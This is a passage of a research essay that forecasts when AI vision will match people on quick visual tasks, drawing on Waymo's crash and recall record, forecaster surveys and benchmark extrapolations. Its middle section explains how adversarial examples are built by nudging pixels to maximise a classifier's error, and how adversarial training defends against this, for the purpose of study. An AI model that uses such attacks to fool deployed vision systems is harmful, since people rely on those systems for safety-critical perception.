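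Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 expected at the human crash rate. They did less well in rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they include those in which someone else ran into the back of a Waymo.

These are the company's own calculations, but they use crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* also accepted Waymo's earlier comparison, which covered 56.7 million miles and found similar reductions. The human injury rate is adjusted upward because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

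Yet the cars have repeatedly made mistakes around roadworks. In April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones six times in the Phoenix area, and in May seven of them drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. In November, three cars entered another construction closure, and a fourth tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite corrections Waymo had made after those in May.

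Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. In December 2025 the company recalled them because some had stopped for a bus and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

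Average crash rates barely reflect failures like these. Waymo said that the November freeway incidents caused no collisions, so even a complete record of crashes would leave them out. Such failures are also hard to fix through training because they are rare. By June, Waymo's fleet had driven enough to meet a situation that comes up once in a million miles about 271 times, but one that comes up once in a hundred million miles only two or three times.

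Some of these were probably not failures of vision. A car that stops for a school bus and then sets off again has presumably detected the bus and made a bad decision. For the construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it didn't recognise the zone. Only the second is clearly a failure at a quick visual task. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass stopped buses, so we would need to know their rate in the same situations to conclude that people do better.

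Waymo can also avoid situations that its cars handle badly. SFist (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,791 vehicles after an empty car drove into standing water in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. According to NHTSA, the interim remedy changed the cars' maps and added weather controls to keep them off fast roads likely to flood. Avoiding those roads is sensible for a taxi service, but a system that declines to answer a category of questions hasn't matched people on it.

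Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks cases like these limit the speed of AI progress in general. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, he argues that software can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing the real job, where data comes slowly and mistakes have serious consequences. Cotra asks whether practice on games, code and simulations might transfer to messier tasks. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer would count against his view.

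His limit applies more to taxis than to the forecast, because a model that misjudges a photograph of a construction zone endangers nobody, and developers can stage such photographs or generate them by computer. But they first have to think of the situation, and Waymo's engineers needed several attempts to handle roadworks even though they had strong reason to think hard about them.

### Pictures altered to fool a model

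People can make a vision system fail deliberately, without waiting for a rare situation. In 2017 a student group at MIT added a pattern too faint for people to notice to a photograph of a cat, and a Google image classifier labelled it guacamole. In Smithsonian magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers acknowledges that human vision does strange things but says that it never mistakes a cat for guacamole.

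Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker takes a picture *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for a small change *δ* that makes the network as wrong as possible:

maximise error(network(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255

The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, moves every value slightly in that direction, and repeats. The usual defence, adversarial training, applies the same attack to the training pictures and trains the network to label the altered pictures correctly. With ten attack steps per picture, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

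The defence works only partly, even on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, where machines had passed Karpathy's score by 2019. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that labelled 93.7 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Its score on attacked pictures was 73.7 per cent, a new record.

To find out whether size alone would close the gap, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results:

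loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

Loss is a measure of error, *N* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and its data grow, but *E* stays constant. The fitted curve levels off at about 90 per cent accuracy. People also score about 90 per cent. Although the task has only ten possible answers, matching that score would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is ten times Kokotajlo's estimate for transformative AI.

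Three members of the research team produced the human score by labelling the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had got wrong. The team assumed that people would have got all the others right. The researchers classed 727 pictures as invalid because they no longer matched their labels. For example, an attack might have turned a horse into a blur, or into something that most of the raters took for another animal. The researchers calculated the scores with and without these pictures.

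| Percentage correct | All attacked pictures | Valid pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7 | 79.5 |
| People (estimated) | 90.5 | 96.5 |

Removing the bad pictures raises both scores by about six points, so the gap stays at 17 points. But the comparison favours the raters, because the attacker tuned the pictures to fool this network, not people. GPT-4, which wasn't the target either, would have scored 85.3 per cent on all the pictures under the same assumption. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the network was the target, although an attacker could presumably have tuned pictures to fool GPT-4 as well.

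The figure of 10³⁰ assumes that developers only scale up the methods of 2024, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by a point with a network less than a third of the size and no more computation, because they chose a better balance between network size and data. They concluded that progress would have to come from better training methods and designs.

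These attacks can also affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures altered to fool a range of vision models. People saw the pictures for a limited time, and the alterations influenced which category they chose. The forecast also limits people's time, so a fair baseline would include the mistakes they make under that limit.

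The reply narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. Influencing people's choices is a weaker effect than making a network call a cat guacamole. As Bartoldson and colleagues note, alterations made with ordinary networks fool people only when they have little time to look, and a full second may be long enough to recover. Alterations made with adversarially trained networks can fool people even when they have longer. But the forecast excludes pictures that still fool most people after a second.

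Whether adversarial examples push the forecast date back depends mainly on who chooses the pictures. They hardly matter on the average reading, because almost no photograph people come across has been altered to fool a machine. On the strict reading, "ordinary photographs altered to fool this system" could count as a new category, and an attacker could produce any number of examples. A forecast that allows this is partly about computer security. Requiring challengers to choose their pictures without access to the system would bring it closer to a comparison of eyesight.

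### Tests made of a model's mistakes

Test builders can produce a similar effect without altering the images. Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of 100,000 quick visual questions wrong, and people answer them all correctly. A researcher who keeps only the model's failures has a test of 1,000 questions on which people score 100 per cent and the model scores zero. If the next model gets half of those right and makes no new mistakes, its error rate on the original questions is 0.5 per cent, but it scores 50 per cent on the new test. Headlines about that score would make it seem far behind people.

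Cotra describes the same problem with a proposed measure of progress in programming, the share of live problems on the code-sharing site GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve a kind of problem, people use it for all problems of that kind, and the ones left are those it can't solve. Cotra and Narayanan call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place.

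Some companies have a commercial reason to keep finding new visual tasks that programs fail. Login checks that ask people to select every square with a traffic light are useful only while people pass them more easily than programs do. When programs catch up, the designers must look for another task that people find easy.

Filtered tests find failures efficiently, but they put the machine at a disadvantage that people don't share. A group of people would also do terribly on a test made up only of questions they had gotten wrong through inattention.

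Retesting on new material removes much of this unfairness. If the model's failures were random, it would get about 99 per cent of the 1,000 questions right on a second attempt. If they have a common cause, such as confusing overlap with contact, it will fail again on new pictures of the same kind. Under the strict reading, a challenger should therefore have to describe the category in words, and someone else should collect the pictures before anyone tests the model on them. The category would qualify only if the model kept making new mistakes in it, so a list of past mistakes wouldn't be enough.

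That rule makes the strict reading fairer, but each time developers fix one category, challengers can still look for another, and they will concentrate on whatever the newest system does worst. They could keep finding weaknesses long after the ones that remain have stopped mattering to anyone else.

### Right answers that come too late

The forecast sets no time limit for machines, which hides how much longer they take than people. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 2,900 tokens of reasoning per question, followed by an answer of about 40. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the answer would begin after 29 seconds. With tools, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each wrote more than 42,000 tokens per question, which would take more than seven minutes at that speed. The tools that raised their scores the most also added the most time to their answers.

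Reducing reasoning saves time but lowers scores, by about 11 points for Astra, and even Astra's lowest tested setting allowed some reasoning. A forecast that required answers within a second would have to use scores this low or lower.

Still, longer reasoning doesn't reliably produce better answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about seven times as many reasoning tokens as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored three points lower. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 30 per cent fewer than GPT-6 Sol and scored 15 points higher. When models with tools failed a question, they typically took more steps than when they succeeded, and sometimes they reasoned their way from a correct first impression to a wrong answer. Better perception should make models faster as well as more accurate, because a model that sees at once which way the diver is facing has less to work out.

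Waymo's cars have to respond to a pedestrian in a fraction of a second, so fast machine vision already exists for one well-funded set of tasks. Nobody yet has a general system that combines this speed with human accuracy on questions it gets without warning. Someone who wanted a robot to catch a toddler heading for the stairs would care about when such a system arrives, and could reasonably object if the forecast were judged to have come true before then.

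### Tasks nobody pays for

Much of what people see at a glance has little commercial value. Better vision can make money in driverless taxis and factory inspection, but few customers would pay extra for a model that could tell which child in a photograph is about to lose a game of musical chairs. Models may lag on tasks like this for that reason alone, even if the tasks are easy.

Once someone does care about a neglected category, labeling images for it is fairly cheap. Producing 100,000 labels takes 139 hours, which at $20 an hour would cost roughly $2,800 for one category and $2.8 million for a thousand. Checking the labels and training the model would add to the cost, but a large developer could afford it just to get a good score. If the question is read as covering every category, publishing the list of categories would itself create an incentive, and several neglected ones might reach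 parity within a year or two of publication.

Money helps less with the strict reading, because a developer can't buy labels for a category nobody has thought of. Even when the category is known, money doesn't guarantee success, as Waymo's record with construction zones suggests. Home robots might do more than any list to bring missing categories to developers' attention and get them funded. A robot that tidies a kitchen has to judge what it can reach, what will fit in a cupboard and whether someone is about to walk into it, so its makers would have to pay for work on many dull categories at once. Customers would also tell them about categories that no researcher had listed.

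## What have forecasters predicted, and what date do current trends imply?

Forecasts of scores on particular vision benchmarks have usually been close, but forecasts of when machines would match human vision in general have mostly been too early.

### Predictions from 1966 to 2023

In July 1966 Papert planned to have MIT's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". They would start by separating simple objects from their backgrounds and finish by naming objects from a known list. The plan was less ambitious than solving vision in one summer, which is how people often retell it. Even so, naming the objects in ordinary photographs took another 46 years if AlexNet's 2012 result counts as success, or 49 if the standard is Karpathy's score.

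Karpathy himself was far more cautious. In October 2012 he wrote an essay about a photograph in which Barack Obama presses his foot on the scales while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice that the foot adds to the reading, that the man doesn't know it's there, and that the people behind him do. Karpathy wrote of computer vision that "we are really, really far away". He gave no date, but he was right that this would take much longer than naming objects. His photograph is now a poor test because people have explained the joke online many times. On new pictures and clips that require similar inferences, the best model listed by Scale Labs in October 2026 was still wrong about 45 per cent of the time.

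In early 2015, soon after Kaiming He and colleagues beat Karpathy's ImageNet score, one person in an online argument predicted that computers would "mop up humans on all vision tasks" in the next few years, which didn't happen. The same person expected the best ImageNet error rate to fall to about 3 per cent that year, because it had been halving annually, and it fell to 3.57 per cent. An opponent replied that most of Karpathy's mistakes had little to do with seeing, whereas most of the machines' mistakes did, and that it wasn't obvious the machines would overcome them within a few years.

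Ng's rule of 2016 was that AI could soon automate most tasks requiring under a second of thought. It holds up better as business advice than as a forecast that machines would soon match people on every such task, which would have been too early. One of his examples was judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and Waymo's cars now injure people much less often than human drivers do. Software also flags abusive posts and scans security video.

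Ngo wrote in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that the systems of 2023 were already 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He required success on most cognitive tasks, and many of his one-second examples were verbal, so he may have been right by his own standard. For vision he was too early, because GPT-4V was still far behind people on BLINK the following year. His prediction about hour-long tasks looks better, because about two years later METR measured time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science. But METR's measure requires completing only half the tasks in those three fields, which is easier than beating experts at most cognitive tasks, as Ngo required.

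### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts asked leading researchers about 32 specific achievements in 2016 and again in 2022. Three concern vision, and AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives their exact wording. The first is sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes after training on completely different classes. The second is recognising a new object in real scenes as well as a typical person can, after seeing one labelled picture of it. A person who has seen one picture of a platypus, for example, can pick out platypuses in nature photographs. The third is producing a realistic video of a scene from a very different angle after watching a short video of it.

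*Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, compares the two surveys' forecasts with what had happened by 2023. The table gives the median year by which researchers gave success a 50% chance.

| Task | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | Mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Recognise an object from one picture | 2024 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
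| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 or not by 2023 |

Alexander's tables are inconsistent about the last task. If machines achieved it in 2021, the first group of researchers predicted a date five years too late.

The 2016 group's prediction for sorting objects was off by only about half a year. The 2022 group thought it was still three years away, although it had happened the year before. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years to express how hard a task feels, and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. Across all 32 tasks, the typical predicted date moved back three years in the six years between surveys.

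The wording of the question also changed the forecast, in one case by six years. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 for the year in which image classification would have an even chance of success, researchers said 2020. When it asked for the chance of success by 2026, they said 50 per cent.

The researchers' poor record on the order in which machines would master tasks is more troubling for a forecast about every category, because they had very little idea which tasks would come last. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted and the actual order.

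AI Impacts also asks researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 2047 from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports 2042 for the latest round, from December 2024. Machines can't do every task until they can do the quick visual ones, so 2042 is a rough upper limit on these researchers' median date for quick visual tasks.

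This limit is loose, because the median rose to 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. The question also concerns workers' tasks, so it may leave out visual tasks that people do at a glance but aren't paid for.

### Predictions on Metaculus

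In early 2021, 33 people on Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts for accuracy, predicted what a composite index of image-classification scores would be two years later. They were slightly too optimistic, expecting 131 when the result was 128.94 (Metaculus, *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index*, 2021).

Other users predicted that the best ImageNet model would get 91.9 per cent of pictures right with a single guess in December 2024, and 93.7 per cent in December 2026. They expected slow progress, which makes sense for a test with so many faulty labels. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters predicted how accurate models trained without extra data would be on miniImageNet, which tests whether a model can recognise a kind of object from one example. Their median for December 2026 was 91 per cent, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 89 to 94 per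 cent.

The forecast closest to the strict reading is a Metaculus forecast of when image recognition will withstand attackers who can try to fool it in any way. The median date was September 2026. That looks too early, since the best network in 2024 was 17 points behind people even when attackers could make only tightly limited changes to tiny pictures.

Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts clearly beat a simple statistical rule both overall and on the AI questions, but by less on AI. They deserve some weight, but neither they nor the surveys include a date for when machines will match people on all quick visual tasks.

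Forecasts for single benchmarks and well-defined tasks, which are closest to the average reading, have been roughly right or, in 2022, too late. Optimists have been years or decades too early about vision as a whole, which is closer to the every-category and strict readings. These errors suggest that a trend from one benchmark should be a better guide to the average reading than to the other two.

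### Extending the trend on Humanity's Sixth Sense

Humanity's Sixth Sense, by Guo and colleagues, reports scores for many recent models, which allow a rough extrapolation. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 34.5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 53.6. People scored 93.1. A straight line through the two models' scores reaches the human score at the end of February 2027. The trend cannot stay linear for long, because the line passes 100 per cent about a month later.

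Log-odds avoid this problem. If *p* is the share of questions a model gets right, then

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Going from 50 to 73 per cent adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does going from 88 to 95. The scale treats the last few mistakes as harder to remove, as they usually are. Fable 5 scores −0.64 on this scale, Astra 0.14 and people 2.60. The two models came out 2.8 months apart, so at the same pace the remaining time is

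(2.60 − 0.14) ÷ ((0.14 + 0.64) ÷ 2.8) ≈ 9 months

That puts parity in mid-2027. Counting only still images, which are closer to quick visual tasks than the clips are, moves the estimate less than a month later.

Other pairs of models give very different dates. The table includes Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September, which Scale Labs lists at 55.4 per cent.

| Earlier model | Later model | Log-odds gained per month | Date of parity |
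|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | 0.72 | December 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | 0.28 | Mid-2027 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.31 | June 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Gemini 4 Argon (September) | 0.23 | August 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.10 | Early 2029 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gemini 4 Argon (September) | 0.08 | Early 2029 |

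The December 2026 date isn't credible because the trend starts from Opus 5, which scored lower than Fable 5, a model that was already out. Starting from the weaker model makes progress look faster than it was. The last row isn't credible either, because Argon's lead over Astra is well within the margin of error. The true gain could be zero, and the line would then never reach the human score.

### Why the extrapolation is weak evidence

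A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit can't show whether progress is steady. Using the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011, the same calculation would have predicted parity with Karpathy's score in about 2027. Replacing the 2010 winner with AlexNet, the 2012 winner, would have moved the prediction to the start of 2015, almost exactly when parity happened. Nobody could have predicted AlexNet from the earlier trend.

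Because the comparison includes models from different companies, some of the apparent progress on Humanity's Sixth Sense could reflect how much each company had worked on vision. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists BabyVision scores in January 2026 of 14.2 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus and 49.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These models were available at the same time, but their scores differ by 1.8 in log-odds, more than twice the rise from Fable 5 to Astra. The trend across Anthropic's Fable models alone implies a date of 2029.

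Sampling error matters less than the choice of models. Guo and colleagues give margins of about four points for the scores of Fable 5 and Astra. If the two errors are independent, the rise between the models could be from 0.55 to 1.02, which puts parity 7 to 13 months after Astra's release. The uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions.

The calculation also assumes that models will solve the remaining questions as quickly as the earlier ones. Repeating it for each of the test's four domains gives February 2027 for abstract inference, June for social understanding, July for temporal and causal questions, and August for physical and spatial ones. But some groups of questions within a domain are harder than the rest. In a single run at its highest setting, Astra got about 22 per cent of the questions about reach right. If it improved on those only as fast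 as on physical questions in general, it would match people on them in early 2028. That date is very rough because there are only 27 such questions, but it shows how a forecast for the whole test can be too early for its hardest part.

Scores may also rise faster now that developers can train for the test. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) announced it on 8 October 2026, after developers had released all the models in the table, so they couldn't have trained those models for it specifically. They now know which kinds of question their models get wrong and can produce similar ones for training. However, a quick rise would be weaker evidence of progress on other visual tasks, because the models might have learned only the kinds of question on the test.

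### A date range for each reading

The ranges below assume that developers keep releasing better models at roughly the present pace, and that a machine must match the accuracy of an ordinary adult but has no time limit. The ranges are judgements, and each should contain the true date about two times in three.

| Reading | Likely range | Central guess |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2027 to 2030 | 2028 |
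| Every category | 2029 to 2034 | 2031 |
| Strict | 2034 to 2048 | About 2040 |

For the average reading, the human target is probably higher than the 93.1 per cent people score on Humanity's Sixth Sense, because a question counts as a quick visual task only if nearly everyone gets it right. Suppose people score 98 per cent on a broad sample of such tasks. Nobody has tested current models on such a sample, but two existing tests suggest what score they might start from.

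The pessimistic starting point is Astra's 55.6 per cent on the still images in Humanity's Sixth Sense. The paces in the table that start from Claude Fable 5 range from 0.10 to 0.28 a month. A model starting from Astra's score would reach 98 per cent in October 2027 at the fastest of these paces, or October 2029 at the slowest. Astra's score probably understates current models' ability, since the test's reviewers removed questions that required only perception.

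*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides an optimistic starting point. Researchers at Google tested 18 models on 544 text and picture prompts that people find easy, and the top five got 96 to 98 per cent right. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. If half the prompts contain pictures, a model that gets 3 per cent of all prompts wrong would get about 4 per cent of the picture prompts wrong. If accuracy on picture prompts is therefore 96 per cent in late November 2026, it would reach 98 per cent in February or July 2027 at the same two paces. This isn't a clean sample of quick tasks either, because some of the prompts take people longer than a second, such as listing the colour of the third letter of every word in a neon sign.

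The four calculations run from early 2027 to late 2029. Extending the range to 2030 allows for the last few mistakes being unusually stubborn.

Kelly and colleagues also found that the top five models averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to get all four prompts in a related family right. Independent mistakes at a 3 per cent rate would account for most of the drop, since 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. The average reading is based on single answers, so this inconsistency doesn't delay it. The inconsistency matters more for the other readings if the failures cluster in particular kinds of picture.

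For the every-category reading, the estimate assumes that five to ten separate weaknesses lie behind the listed categories, that each has an even chance of being gone by 2028, and that the chance of a weakness remaining halves every one to two years. This pace is a guess based on error rates. The best models' error rate on plain drawings halved about every eight months between 2024 and 2026, while the winning error rate on ImageNet halved every 21 months. Under these assumptions, the chance that all the weaknesses are gone reaches 50% after two or three more halvings, which gives 2030 to 2034. The faster trends on Humanity's Sixth Sense justify starting the range a year earlier, in 2029. The estimate also assumes that someone publishes the list soon, giving developers a reason to work on neglected categories.

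The strict reading requires guessing how many weaknesses nobody has found yet. If there are 50, it would take about five halvings after 2028 to have an even chance of fixing them all. If there are 1,000, it would take nine to ten. At one to two years per halving, that gives 2033 to 2047, or 2034 to 2048 after adding a year of open challenge. Doubling the number of weaknesses adds only about one halving, so a wrong guess matters less than the risk that a few weaknesses, perhaps involving depth or viewpoint, are much harder than the rest and require a new idea.

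The range for the strict reading could also be much too late. In the discussion of *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo guessed that the length of task AI can handle would grow tenfold about every year and a half. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then speed up as AI took over more of AI research. If he is right, the time between halvings will shrink, which would bring the strict date forward the most because it depends on the most halvings. But if challengers may alter ordinary photographs to fool the system they are testing, the date could be later or never arrive, because they may never run out of new categories.
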